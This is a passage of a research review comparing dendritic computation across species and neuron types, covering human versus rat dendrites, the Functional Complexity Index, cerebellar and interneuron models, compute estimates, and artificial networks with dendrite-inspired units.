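
Voltage faded at the same rate in rat and human dendrites. A steady signal travelling towards the soma lost half its size over about 455 micrometres. But the human dendrites were much longer. In two example cells, recording sites at comparable positions in the dendritic trees were 536 micrometres from the soma in the rat and 1,256 micrometres in the human. If a signal kept halving at the same rate, it would reach the soma with 44% of its original size in the rat cell and 15% in the human cell. Current injected at the rat site set off a broad dendritic spike and a burst of spikes at the soma, while current injected at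 the human site produced dendritic spikes that died out on the way to the soma.

Human dendritic spikes were also weaker and briefer than those in rats. When the experimenters held the soma of rat neurons at a fixed voltage so that it couldn't fire, the rat dendritic spikes became as weak and brief as the human ones. Holding the dendrite's voltage fixed instead eliminated bursts at the soma, which were already rare in human cells. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from weaker interaction between the two ends of the cell, not from a different set of ion channels.

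Ion channels are more thinly spread in human dendrites than in rat dendrites. Membrane patches from far out on human dendrites carried about a third as much current through one type of channel as rat patches did, though the human patches came from only two patients. In a biophysical model, lengthening a rat dendrite reproduced the behaviour of human dendrites when the number of channels stayed the same, but not when channels were added to keep their density constant.

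Greater electrical separation could allow parts of the dendritic tree to process their inputs more independently. But if the far dendrites have little effect on the soma, a model that only has to predict the cell's spikes could ignore much of what happens in those dendrites. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues point out that the pattern of synaptic input or chemical signals in a living brain might compensate for the distance.

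### A calcium spike that can compute XOR

The best-known difference between human and rodent dendrites is an unusual kind of spike that Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*. They found it by recording from the soma and apical dendrite of neurons in slices of human cortex. The spike was largest when the stimulus was just strong enough to trigger it, and got smaller as the stimulus got stronger. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the dendrites kept firing when the researchers blocked sodium entry, but stopped when they blocked calcium.

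An ordinary threshold unit cannot compute XOR because its output never falls as its input grows. These dendritic spikes remove that obstacle. The following formula captures the idea, with values chosen for illustration:

b(I) = 0 if I < θ; otherwise e^(−(I − θ)/k)

I is the total input to the branch, θ is the threshold, and k sets how quickly the spike shrinks as I rises above θ. Suppose θ is 1, k is 0.3, and each of two inputs contributes 1.1.

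| Active inputs | Total input | Size of the dendritic spike |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1.1 | 0.72 |
| Second only | 1.1 | 0.72 |
| Both | 2.2 | 0.02 |

If a spike must reach a size of 0.5 to affect the soma, the branch computes XOR without any inhibition. With these values, this works only if each input alone has a strength between 1 and 1.21, because a weaker input triggers no spike and a stronger one triggers a spike too small to affect the soma.

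The recordings established how the spike depends on stimulus strength. The XOR result came from a biophysical model. Gidon and colleagues gave the model's apical dendrite spikes like those they had recorded, then activated two groups of synapses separately or together. The dendrite responded to either group alone but not to both together. The simulated soma performed an OR-like operation on the dendritic signals, so the neuron's final output need not follow XOR.

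It is also unclear how distinctively human these spikes are. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* states that rat layer 2/3 neurons lack the current behind them. But Matthew Larkum, senior author of the 2020 study, said in a news item from ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre, that researchers knew almost nothing about these dendrites in other species or about how they behave in an active brain. Other dendritic events look more alike across species. According to Jones in *New Window Into Brain's Computational Function*, both human and rat layer 2/3 dendrites produce sodium spikes.

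### How easily human dendrites produce NMDA spikes

NMDA receptors caused most of the complexity in the simulated rat neuron that the seven-layer network imitated, so species differences in these receptors could matter a lot. In *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2018), Guy Eyal and colleagues concluded that human synapses have more NMDA receptors than rodent synapses and that the human receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Hunt and colleagues (2023) also found evidence of more NMDA receptors per synapse in humans.

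Eyal's group then used biophysical models to count how many NMDA spikes a layer 2/3 neuron could produce at once without the spikes affecting one another or triggering a spike at the axon. They found about 25 for the human cell and 14 for the rat cell. They treat these counts as lower bounds on the number of dendritic subunits, because branches that interfere with each other when active together could still act separately at different times. The counts also depend on background activity.

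Experiments on real dendrites gave a less favourable result. In *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation in human layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons*, Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) released glutamate onto dendrites from a fine pipette and also stimulated nearby synapses. Human neurons produced NMDA spikes, but much less readily than rodent neurons. Simulations suggested that human dendrites are harder to excite because they are thicker. By Rall's 3/2-power rule, a branch 1.5 times as thick needs about 1.8 times as much current for the same depolarisation.

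Both sets of findings can be right. A human synapse might have more NMDA receptors, while its branch needs more synapses before those receptors amplify one another. Testa-Silva's evidence on how easily a branch fires is more direct, because it comes from triggering spikes in real dendrites.

The location of the synapses further complicates the comparison. Yoon (2024), in *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, measured how large the response at the soma had to be before inputs to a branch began to reinforce each other. This threshold changed in proportion to the synapses' distance from the apical trunk, and the same relationship held throughout the tree. The recordings came from 172 cells from 22 patients, 17 with epilepsy and five with tumours. Rodent neurons followed similar rules in both upper and lower layers. Human and rodent dendrites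 may therefore integrate inputs by the same rule, and comparing synapses at different distances from the trunk could make an effect of location look like a difference between species.

### Measuring complexity with a fixed network

The group that trained the seven-layer network has since compared human and rat neurons using a score called the Functional Complexity Index (FCI). They use the same network to imitate every neuron and measure how badly it does, rather than looking for the smallest network that can imitate each one. The study first appeared as a 2024 preprint by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in July 2026.

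The researchers built biophysical models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons from the reconstructed shapes of real cells, using three cells per species from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. They put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so larger cells received more inputs. They took the rat synapse properties from published rat data and the human ones from Eyal's 2018 study. All the cells had the same passive membrane properties, including a capacitance of 1 µF/cm², so the comparison doesn't depend on the disputed low value.

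The researchers ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each cell with random input, or about 1.4 days of activity per cell. They adjusted the input rates so that every cell fired about once a second. They used 10,000 of the simulations to train a temporal convolutional network with three layers of 128 units to predict the cell's voltage and spikes.

The score converts the network's AUC for spike prediction into a complexity index:

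FCI = log₁₀[1000 · (1 − AUC)] / log₁₀[1000 · (1 − 0.9)]

The denominator is log₁₀ 100, or 2. An AUC of 0.99 makes the numerator log₁₀ 10, or 1, so the FCI is 0.5. The FCI is 0 at an AUC of 0.999 and 1 at an AUC of 0.9.

The group calls the AUC "normalized", but they don't rescale it. According to Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, where the group released the trained networks, they calculated it on a subset of test simulations in which the cell fired exactly once a second on average. This prevents differences in firing rate from affecting the comparison. For each cell, they trained three networks from different random starting points and reported the lowest of the three FCI scores. The averages by layer were as follows:

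| Layer | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.210 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.228 | 0.378 |
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.374 |
| 6 | 0.214 | 0.347 |
| All cells | 0.224 | 0.380 |

Every human cell scored higher than every rat cell. The human average was 70% higher, but the index is logarithmic, so this doesn't mean 70% more computation. The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.9942 for the human cells and 0.9972 for the rat cells. For a typical human cell, about six of every 1,000 silent milliseconds would rank above a given spike, compared with three for a typical rat cell.

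A three-layer network would therefore have met the 0.99 AUC target used for the seven-layer network on all 24 cells. These included a rat layer 5 neuron from Hay and colleagues, whose FCI of 0.234 corresponds to an AUC of 0.997. The earlier simulation of such a neuron was probably harder to imitate because its dendrites had active channels, although the synapses and training also differed.

### What raises the score

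Aizenbud and colleagues tested whether the difference came from the cells' shapes or their synapses by giving all 24 cells rat synapses. The human average fell from 0.38 to about 0.26, still above the rat average of 0.22, so synapses accounted for roughly three quarters of the difference between species and shape for the rest.

The researchers also tried two hybrid synapses. One combined rat conductances with the steeper human voltage dependence, and the other combined human conductances with the rat voltage dependence. Each raised the score only slightly above that of cells with rat synapses, while the full human synapse raised it considerably. The large increase seems to require both stronger synapses and NMDA receptors with a steeper voltage dependence. Both properties came from models of layer 2/3 neurons, but the researchers used them in every human layer.

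The dispute over NMDA spikes affects this result less than it might seem, because the models include the real shapes of human dendrites and so can account for the effect of thick branches that Testa-Silva's group identified. But if the human receptor values are wrong, much of the species difference could disappear.

Of 58 measurements of the cells' shapes, the total surface area of the dendrites best predicted the FCI, explaining 74% of the variance. The number of branches between two branch points explained only 29%. Adding the length of the longest of these branches to the surface area raised the variance explained to 81%, and the best set of four measurements explained 88%. With only 24 cells and 58 measurements to choose from, some of that improvement could be due to chance. Aizenbud and colleagues also report that 23 measurements explain all the variance, which is expected because a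 linear formula with 23 measurements and a constant can nearly always fit 24 points perfectly.

Part of the effect of size may arise because larger cells have more synapses. A cell that combines more inputs can be harder to predict, even if it doesn't combine them in a more complex way. This isn't an artefact, since real neurons with longer dendrites also generally receive more inputs.

The differences between layers are less certain. Layer 5 scored highest in rats and layer 2/3 in humans, where layer 2/3 takes up a larger share of the cortex. But each average comes from only three cells, and the difference between layers 5 and 2/3 in rats barely reached statistical significance. More importantly, the simulated dendrites had no voltage-gated sodium or calcium channels, so the rat layer 5 cells lacked their large calcium spikes and the human layer 2/3 cells lacked the spikes that Gidon's group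 found. Adding these channels could change the ranking.

### From a higher score to human cognition

The Hebrew University's press release on the study, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, goes well beyond the results. The study didn't measure cognition or test whether a network of high-scoring cells could learn or solve anything that a network of low-scoring cells could not. Dolan (2026) notes in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* that the work relied entirely on simulated neurons.

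The score also depends on the network used to measure it. A very powerful network would predict every cell well and hide the differences between them, while a very weak one could exaggerate them. The researchers repeated the test on some of the cells with two-layer and seven-layer networks and found nearly the same ranking, so the order seems more reliable than the exact values. The FCI can't be converted into FLOP/s, because it measures the error of a network of fixed depth and width, not the computation needed to reach a given accuracy.

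A comparison between two species also can't show which of their many differences matters for intelligence. If dendritic area is the main feature of a neuron's shape that raises the score, the large pyramidal neurons of other big-brained mammals might score highly too. Aizenbud and colleagues suggest testing nonhuman primates, which would help distinguish specifically human properties from the effects of neuron size.

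## How complexity varies between cell types and brain regions

Most of the evidence that neurons are highly complex comes from the layer 5 pyramidal cell, which is among the largest and most active cells in the cortex. In awake rodents, the thickest layer 5 cells typically fire several times a second, while layer 2/3 pyramidal cells often fire less than once a second. Most of the brain's neurons are outside the cerebral cortex. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, which helps control movement.

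The differences in size are enormous. These are rough typical values:

| Cell | Total length of dendrites | Excitatory inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellar granule cell | 0.06 mm | About 4 |
| Fast-spiking basket cell, rat hippocampus | 4 mm | 15,000 |
| Layer 5 pyramidal cell, rat | 10 to 15 mm | 10,000 |
| Layer 2/3 pyramidal cell, human | 12 mm | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| CA1 pyramidal cell, rat | 13 mm | 30,000 |
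| Purkinje cell, human | 20 to 64 mm | 38,000 to 1 million |

### Granule cells

Granule cells make up nearly all the neurons in the cerebellum and the great majority of those in the whole brain. Each has about four dendrites, roughly 15 micrometres long. Each dendrite usually connects to a single mossy fibre, one of the axons that bring signals into the cerebellum.

Granule cell dendrites are too short for an input's location to matter much. With the membrane values used earlier for the cable equation, a dendrite 0.7 micrometres thick has a length constant of about 480 micrometres, so a steady signal shrinks by at most 3% over 15 micrometres. The whole cell is therefore at nearly the same voltage, as in a point-neuron model. Granule cells have NMDA receptors, but in such a compact cell these would amplify the total input instead of the input to one branch.

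There is also some evidence that granule cells add up their inputs linearly. *Neural Evidence of the Cerebellum as a State Predictor* analysed recordings from monkeys making wrist movements and found that weighted sums of mossy fibre activity could explain the firing rates of Purkinje cells, which receive their input through granule cells. One explanation is that each granule cell sums its inputs, as earlier recordings from a cerebellum-like structure in electric fish suggested. The monkey evidence is indirect. One monkey's data also included only 94 mossy fibres, and the experimenters recorded the cells in separate sessions, some of them years apart.

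### How large a human Purkinje cell is

The flat, densely branched dendrites of Purkinje cells receive input from the axons of granule cells, called parallel fibres.

Masoli, Sanchez-Ponce and colleagues (2024), in *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity*, reconstructed 19 mouse cells and six human cells, the latter from two autopsies. Total dendritic length averaged 20 millimetres in the human cells, with about 38,000 spines, and 2.8 millimetres in the mouse cells, with about 5,000. Three other human cells, recorded in slices of tissue removed during surgery, had firing patterns similar to those of mouse cells.

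In *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites* (2025), Busch and Hansel found much larger cells in both species. Their five human cells averaged 64 millimetres of dendrite, and their five mouse cells averaged 6 millimetres. They counted 6.8 spines per micrometre in humans, compared with about 2 in the earlier study. From these measurements, they estimate that a human Purkinje cell receives 500,000 to 1 million inputs and a mouse cell receives 30,000 to 40,000.

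Differences in method probably explain much of the gap, since the mouse figures also disagree by a factor of two in length and by even more in spine count. Masoli's group reconstructed human cells from sections 300 micrometres thick, which may have cut off some branches, though they judged that most of each tree was present. Busch and Hansel estimated their losses at under 5%, but their highest estimates probably depend on clusters of swellings on human dendrites, and they couldn't tell with their microscope whether each swelling was a separate synapse.

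### How many units a Purkinje cell contains

Masoli's group used biophysical models to estimate how many parts of the dendritic tree could act independently. They injected a current that oscillated ten times a second into one dendritic segment and counted how many segments it affected. The average was about 15 in the human models and 31 in the mouse models. A human cell has about 750 spiny segments and a mouse cell about 250. Dividing these counts by the averages gives 51 independent units in a human cell and eight in a mouse cell.

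If each unit can be either on or off, a human cell has 2⁵¹ possible states, or about 2 quadrillion, and a mouse cell has 2⁸, or 256. Masoli and colleagues call these figures upper limits, because many states could produce the same output. The figures are also a poor guide to how much computation a model needs. A model with 51 similar units needs about 6.4 times as much as one with eight, regardless of how many states are possible. The human cell has about 750 spines per unit and the mouse cell about 630, so on these figures the human cell is larger but not more finely divided.

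The number of units also depends on the cutoff for deciding whether one segment affects another. The human models used synapses based on animal data because no one had recorded the relevant synaptic currents in human cerebellum.

### Evidence that Purkinje cells are nearly linear

Many experiments have found simple relationships in Purkinje cell activity, even though these cells have so many inputs and their dendrites can fire calcium spikes. Chen, Augustine and Chadderton (2016), in *The cerebellum linearly encodes whisker position during voluntary movement*, recorded from Purkinje cells in living mice. The cells' firing rate changed in proportion to the shift in the midpoint of the whiskers' sweep.

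*A New Approach for Determining Phase Response Curves* tested in brain slices how a small input changes the time of the next spike. When the cell fired fewer than 50 times a second, the effect was the same no matter when the input arrived between two spikes. The cell therefore acted as an almost perfect integrator, which is simpler than the leaky integrate-and-fire model because its inputs don't fade. At higher firing rates, the timing of the input mattered. *Beyond synaptic plasticity* goes further and proposes that the parts of the cerebellum that control walking form a network of linear functions.

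The slice experiment is stronger evidence about the cell itself. In the whisker experiment, other cells may already have turned the movement signal into a form that the Purkinje cell could pass on, so a linear relationship between firing and movement doesn't show that the dendrites add their inputs linearly.

A simulation suggests how a Purkinje cell can both respond linearly to input and produce dendritic spikes. Zang and De Schutter (2021), in *The Cellular Electrophysiological Properties Underlying Multiplexed Coding in Purkinje Cells*, divided a model's spiny dendrites into 22 branches and activated different numbers of synapses on each. The local response at first grew in proportion to the number of synapses. In one branch, 35 simultaneous inputs triggered a calcium spike, and further inputs barely changed its size. The soma then fired a burst of spikes and paused.

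The threshold varied greatly between branches, and nine of the 22 never produced a spike, even with 70 active synapses. A branch can fire only if its calcium current exceeds the current it loses to the rest of the tree, so small or strongly connected branches are less likely to fire. The threshold also depends on the cell's state. Making the dendrite just 1 mV more negative raised it from 35 synapses to 45 in the tested branch. Simultaneous input from so many synapses isn't necessary, though, because groups of ten synapses activated ten times at 200 Hz also triggered a spike.

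The same cell could respond almost linearly to weak input but need a separate threshold for each branch to describe its response to strong, clustered input. It is uncertain how often such strong, clustered input occurs in a living animal. A very small model may be enough for some purposes. *Simulation of alcohol action upon a detailed Purkinje neuron model* (Forrest, 2015) reduced a 1,089-compartment model to two compartments, which made it run more than 400 times faster. The reduced model reproduced the full model's electrical behaviour, including its response to alcohol, but two compartments can't distinguish inputs to 22 branches.

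### Hippocampal and striatal cells

Hippocampal pyramidal cells, the basis of the original two-layer model, resemble those of the cortex more closely. The dendrites of a CA1 cell have a total length of 18.6 millimetres in humans, 12.9 in rats and 3.7 in mice, according to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. CA3 cells vary less between species, at 12.5, 7.5 and 6.5 millimetres. The rat CA1 cell is therefore closer in size to the human cell than to the mouse cell, so grouping rats and mice together as rodents can be misleading when comparing neurons.

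Carlsmith lists a 2007 model that used recorded input spikes to predict the spikes of CA3 cells in rats performing a memory task, reportedly with about 95% accuracy at millisecond resolution. As with the layer 5 cell, though, high accuracy may mean little if the neuron is mostly silent.

Larger neurons don't always behave differently from smaller ones. *Mouse and human striatal projection neurons compared* examined the main neurons of the striatum, a region beneath the cortex involved in selecting actions. The human cells are notably larger, but in simulations they responded much like mouse cells. The study concludes that the mouse cell is a valid model for the human one.

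### Fast-spiking interneurons

Interneurons mainly signal to nearby cells, and most in the cortex and hippocampus are inhibitory. Fast-spiking basket cells, one of the main types, form synapses around the somas of other neurons and can quickly stop them from firing. Neuroscientists have often treated basket cells as point neurons.

An interneuron's spiking is fairly easy to predict from current injected into the soma. Carlsmith cites a 2009 result in which an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted 82% of an interneuron's spikes, compared with 60% of a pyramidal cell's. However, injecting current into the soma bypasses the dendrites.

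In *Challenging the point neuron dogma*, Alexandra Tzilivaki, George Kastellakis and Panayiota Poirazi built biophysical models of eight basket cells, five from the rat hippocampus and three from the front of the mouse cortex. They found two kinds of branch in every cell. Larger branches produced sodium spikes, so the combined effect of neighbouring inputs was greater than the sum of their separate effects. In smaller branches, the combined effect was less than the sum.

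Small branches have a high input resistance, so each input causes a large, rapid voltage change. This opens A-type potassium channels, which quickly pull the voltage back down before the branch can fire. As a result, the simulated cells fired faster when their inputs were scattered than when they were clustered, the opposite of what the two-layer model of a pyramidal cell predicts. Widening the dendrites and removing the A-type channels eliminated the difference.

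The researchers then fitted two networks to the cells' firing rates. One added inputs linearly, while the other had a middle layer with a separate nonlinear function for each kind of branch. As with the simulated CA1 cell, the linear network did fairly well when the number of active synapses varied widely. Its weakness became clear when the number was fixed and only the locations varied. These are averages for the eight cells:

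| Active synapses | Variance explained by the linear network | Variance explained by the two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62% | 84% |
| 40 | 57% | 86% |
| 60 | 50% | 80% |

This is good evidence that location affects the simulated cells, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to point neurons. Most point neuron models have a nonlinear output function, which the linear network lacked. The test also included extreme clustering that may be rare in a living brain, and it measured average firing rates instead of spike times. The two kinds of branch persisted when the simulated cell received background input, but that test didn't measure how well each network predicted the cell's output.

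### A neuron with a known task

For most of these cells, researchers don't know exactly what the neuron has to compute, so they can't tell which details a model can safely leave out. The lobula giant movement detector, a visual neuron in the locust, is an exception. It responds to objects on a collision course with the locust and helps trigger an escape.

Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues found that its firing rate, after a short delay, roughly follows

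firing rate ≈ c · θ′ · e^(−αθ)

Here θ is the angle the object takes up in the locust's view, θ′ is how fast that angle is growing, and c and α are constants. Excitation reflects the object's expanding edges, while inhibition reflects its size and arrives on separate dendrites. As the object approaches, the firing rate rises with θ′ until growing inhibition brings it down.

For an object of half-width l approaching at speed v, the formula predicts that firing peaks at a time α · l/v before collision. At that moment,

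θ = 2 · arctan(1/α)

The peak therefore always comes at the same angular size, whatever the object's real size or speed. If α is 4.7, that angle is 24 degrees. In 2002, Gabbiani and colleagues used experiments in living locusts to argue that the neuron carries out the multiplication itself. It would subtract a signal for size from one for the logarithm of speed, and its spiking mechanism would then approximate an exponential:

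e^(ln θ′ − αθ) = θ′ · e^(−αθ)

This formula is much simpler than a compartmental model, but it doesn't describe everything the cell does. Richard Dewell and Gabbiani reported in 2018 that the neuron also responds more strongly to a coherent expanding object than to the same changes in light scattered across the view. Blocking HCN ion channels removed this difference and made the locusts worse at escaping. This is unusually direct evidence that a neuron's membrane properties matter for behaviour, though it comes from a highly specialised insect cell.

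### Which cells deep networks have imitated

*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) proposed using deep networks to compare CA1 cells, cortical pyramidal cells and Purkinje cells. The closest thing so far is the Functional Complexity Index, but all 24 cells in the collection of trained networks on Hugging Face are cortical pyramidal cells.

Other fits extend the range of cells, but usually with a different task:

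| Cell type | Input to the model | What the network imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical pyramidal cells | Thousands of synapses or fewer | Simulated spikes and voltage |
| A basal ganglia neuron | Nine synapses | Simulated voltage |
| CA1 pyramidal cell | Steady current at the soma | Simulated voltage |
| Three types of human inhibitory neuron | Steady current at the soma | Simulated voltage |
| Retinal ganglion cells | Images | Recorded spikes |

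The basal ganglia fit comes from *Mapping Biological Neuron Dynamics into an Interpretable Two-layer Artificial Neural Network* (2023), which also fitted layer 2/3 cells with 749 synapses and layer 5 cells with 1,278. The 2026 work by Ghafourpour and colleagues covers 37 inhibitory neurons. The retinal networks imitate all the processing between the light and the ganglion cell, so they don't isolate a single neuron.

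Few studies, if any, seem to have made comparable fits to Purkinje, granule and basket cells with realistic synaptic input. A granule cell would probably be easy to imitate. NMDA receptors caused most of the complexity in the layer 5 simulation, and basket cells have few of them, so a basket cell might also need a smaller network than a pyramidal cell. The result for Purkinje cells would probably depend on how often the chosen input triggered dendritic spikes.

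### What the mixture does to the average

Suppose that modelling dendrites makes cortical neurons m times as expensive and leaves all others unchanged. If every neuron starts with a cost of 1, the average cost per neuron is

average = (16m + 70) / 86 ≈ 1 + 0.19 · (m − 1)

A multiplier of 10 for cortical neurons therefore raises the average across all neurons to only 2.7, and a multiplier of 100 raises it to 19. Each increase is less than a fifth of what it would be if the multiplier applied to every neuron. The review of human neocortex puts the cortex's share of neurons slightly higher, at 20 to 25%, which would raise that fraction to at most a quarter.

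But this calculation gives a granule cell with four inputs the same starting compute estimate as a pyramidal cell with 10,000. If the starting estimate is instead proportional to the number of inputs, 16 billion cortical neurons with 10,000 inputs each contribute 160 trillion units. The 69 billion cerebellar neurons, nearly all of them granule cells, add less than 0.3 trillion. Perhaps 20 million Purkinje cells with 500,000 inputs each add 10 trillion, and the roughly 1 billion neurons elsewhere add another 10 trillion if they resemble cortical cells.

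If most of the cost comes from synapses, the cortex accounts for almost 90% of the starting cost, and a cortical multiplier of 10 raises the average about ninefold. The many granule cells therefore barely lower the average multiplier, whereas they would lower it greatly if each neuron had the same basic cost.

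## Artificial neurons modelled on dendrites

Most artificial networks are still built from simple units much like Rosenblatt's perceptron. Some machine-learning researchers have added dendrites to these units to see whether the networks learn better or need fewer parameters. Unlike fitting a network to a simulated neuron, these experiments can test whether a feature borrowed from dendrites helps with a task, though they can't show what real neurons do.

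### Sparse networks with branches

In *Parameter efficient dendritic-tree neurons outperform perceptrons* (2022), Ilenna Jones and Konrad Kording built a classifier from a single branching tree that received each input several times. They reported that it was about as accurate as ordinary networks with a similar number of parameters on two-class image classification tasks. Chavlis and Poirazi extended the idea to whole layers of neurons in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024; final version in *Nature Communications*, January 2025).

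The artificial neuron follows the formula of the two-layer model of the pyramidal neuron, with a constant added to each sum. The dendrites and the soma apply the same function, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. Each dendrite receives 16 pixels and connects to only one soma. In the most efficient version, the pixels come from a small patch of the image. A unit in a fully connected network receives all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, so it has 49 times as many input weights as a dendrite.

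The table gives the best accuracy of each design on five sets of small images.

| Image set | Dendrites, local patches | Dendrites, all pixels | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 90.3% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 91.9% | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 83.2% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 57.0% | 60.1% | 49.1% |

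On the first four datasets, the accuracies are nearly the same. The larger gain is in size. Dendritic networks with restricted inputs matched the best fully connected network while using 10 to 1,000 times fewer trainable parameters. They also did better when the images arrived sorted by class, so that each training step contained only one kind of clothing. The best dendritic network then reached 59.7% accuracy, against 28.5% for the fully connected one.

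The baseline was weak, though. Convolutional networks, which also process local patches, have long exceeded 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. All the networks used the same default training settings, which treated them equally but may have kept some from reaching their best accuracy. Chavlis and Poirazi did try other learning rates and standard remedies for overfitting on the fully connected network, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

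They also tested networks with randomly placed sparse connections. The dendritic networks kept only a smaller advantage over these when both sampled the image in the same way. The saving therefore seems to come more from having few connections and local inputs than from the tree structure. Having fewer parameters did not reduce the arithmetic in training. The software had to multiply the weights by a grid of ones and zeros after every step to keep the missing connections at zero, which added floating-point operations.

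### Gating by context

A network that learns one task after another tends to overwrite the weights it needed for the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, used dendrites to reduce it. Their unit keeps the ordinary weighted sum and multiplies it by a gate:

y = (w · x + b) × σ(maxⱼ uⱼ · c)

Here x is the input, and c is a context vector that indicates the current task. Each dendritic segment j has its own weights uⱼ, and the segment that responds most strongly sets the gate. In practice, the group chose the response with the largest absolute value and kept its sign. The sigmoid σ turns that response into a number between 0 and 1. If the weighted sum is 2, a dendritic response of 3 leaves an output of 1.9, while a response of −3 cuts it to 0.09. Only the most active units in a layer then stay on, and training changes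 only their weights. Different tasks therefore come to use largely different sets of units.

In one test, a simulated robot arm learned ten tasks together, such as opening a drawer and pushing a button. The network with dendrites succeeded 87.5% of the time on average, while an ordinary network succeeded 76.6% of the time. The ordinary network had slightly more parameters, 8.0 million against 7.4 million, and received the same task label. A larger ordinary network with 9.2 million parameters did no better, succeeding 73.1% of the time.

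The other test used handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently for each task. The dendritic network classified 94.6% of the digits correctly across all tasks after learning ten in sequence, and 81.4% after learning 100. Guessing would give 10%. Adding Synaptic Intelligence, a method that protects weights important for earlier tasks, raised accuracy after 100 tasks to 91.6%.

The dendrites account for only part of the improvement. The ordinary network in the robot test also lacked sparse connections and the rule that silences most units, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of dendrites. In the digit test, the group varied dendrites and sparse activity separately and found that they worked much better together than either did alone. Making activity less sparse reduced accuracy sharply, while adding dendritic segments improved it only a little.

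The dendrites can also add many weights. In the digit test, each unit had one dendritic segment per task, and the context vector had as many entries as an image has pixels. For 100 tasks and 4,096 units, this requires about 320 million dendritic weights if every segment receives the whole vector, compared with fewer than 6 million ordinary weights even without sparse connections.

Iyer and colleagues conclude that a larger or deeper ordinary network is not equivalent to one with dendrites. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that new learning interfered with earlier learning more in the ordinary networks they trained than in the dendritic ones. It doesn't show that ordinary networks cannot represent the same solution, and the group calls for tests on harder problems.

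### Branches with different time constants

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal dendritic heterogeneity incorporated with spiking neural networks for learning multi-timescale dynamics*, added branches to the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Each branch has a current that fades at its own speed:

i(t + 1) = α · i(t) + (1 − α) · I(t + 1)

I is the weighted input to the branch, and α is the fraction of the current that remains after each step, like κ in the ELM neuron. Training adjusts α along with the weights. The branch currents drive the soma, whose voltage resets after each spike. The branches never reset, so they can retain the effects of input from before the spike.

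These branches are linear, so the design tests the value of several timescales rather than of dendritic spikes. In one experiment, a network had to compute XOR on a slow signal and a fast one. Ordinary spiking neurons in a single layer scored well below 75%, and neurons with two branches did much better. But neurons with one branch reached about 99% when the network had a second layer or connections within the layer, so connections between neurons could replace the extra branches.

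The group also used recordings of spoken digits and commands converted into spikes.

| Task | Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Branched neurons | 50,000 | 92.1% |
| Digits | Best earlier spiking network | 140,000 | 90.4% |
| Digits | LSTM | 430,000 | 89.2% |
| Commands | Branched neurons | 350,000 | 82.5% |
| Commands | Best earlier spiking network | 770,000 | 74.2% |
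| Commands | LSTM | 430,000 | 73.1% |

The branched networks were smaller because the group divided each neuron's inputs among its branches instead of repeating them. However, the scores they were compared with came from earlier publications, whose networks had different layouts and training. In a closer comparison, between one-layer networks, giving each neuron a single branch improved accuracy by 4.65 points on digits and 5.16 on commands. That gain came from the extra memory, since one branch can't divide up the input. Adding more branches improved accuracy further, but only up to a certain number.

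Zheng and colleagues left convolutional networks out of most of their comparisons. They also warn that copying biological neurons too literally can harm performance, because the equations become complicated and have many settings to tune.

### One large unit on long sequences

The ELM neuron, which can match the simulated layer 5 cell with a few thousand parameters, also works as a general-purpose sequence model. Spieler and colleagues tested it on the Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with long inputs. In the hardest task, Pathfinder-X, the model receives a 128-by-128 image one pixel at a time and, after 16,384 steps, classifies whether a path connects two dots, with 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

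| Task | ELM | Chrono-LSTM | Transformer | S4 | Mega |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder-X | 77.3% | Failed | Failed | 88.1% | 98.0% |
| Pathfinder (smaller images) | 71.2% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 86.1% | 96.0% |
| Image | 49.6% | 46.1% | 42.4% | 87.3% | 90.4% |
| ListOps (nested operations) | 46.8% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| Text | 80.3% | 75.4% | 64.3% | 76.0% | 90.4% |
| Retrieval | 84.9% | 82.9% | 57.5% | 87.1% | 91.3% |

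The Chrono-LSTM is an LSTM set up to remember for longer, and the transformer is the design behind most language models. S4 and Mega are multi-layer networks built for long sequences. They have about 600,000 parameters, while the ELM has 100,000 to 200,000, so its smaller size partly explains why it scores lower than they do. The Chrono-LSTM is the fairest comparison because it has about as many parameters as the ELM. The ELM beats it by 0.4 to 4.9 points on every task except Pathfinder-X.

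The ELM that scored 77% on Pathfinder-X had 150 memory units, compared with about 20 when it imitated the layer 5 cell, and the experimenters matched its time constants to the length of the task. The score therefore does not show that a cortical neuron could solve the task. The experimenters suggest that layers of ELM neurons might perform as well as the purpose-built networks.

### Dendrites as a channel for error signals

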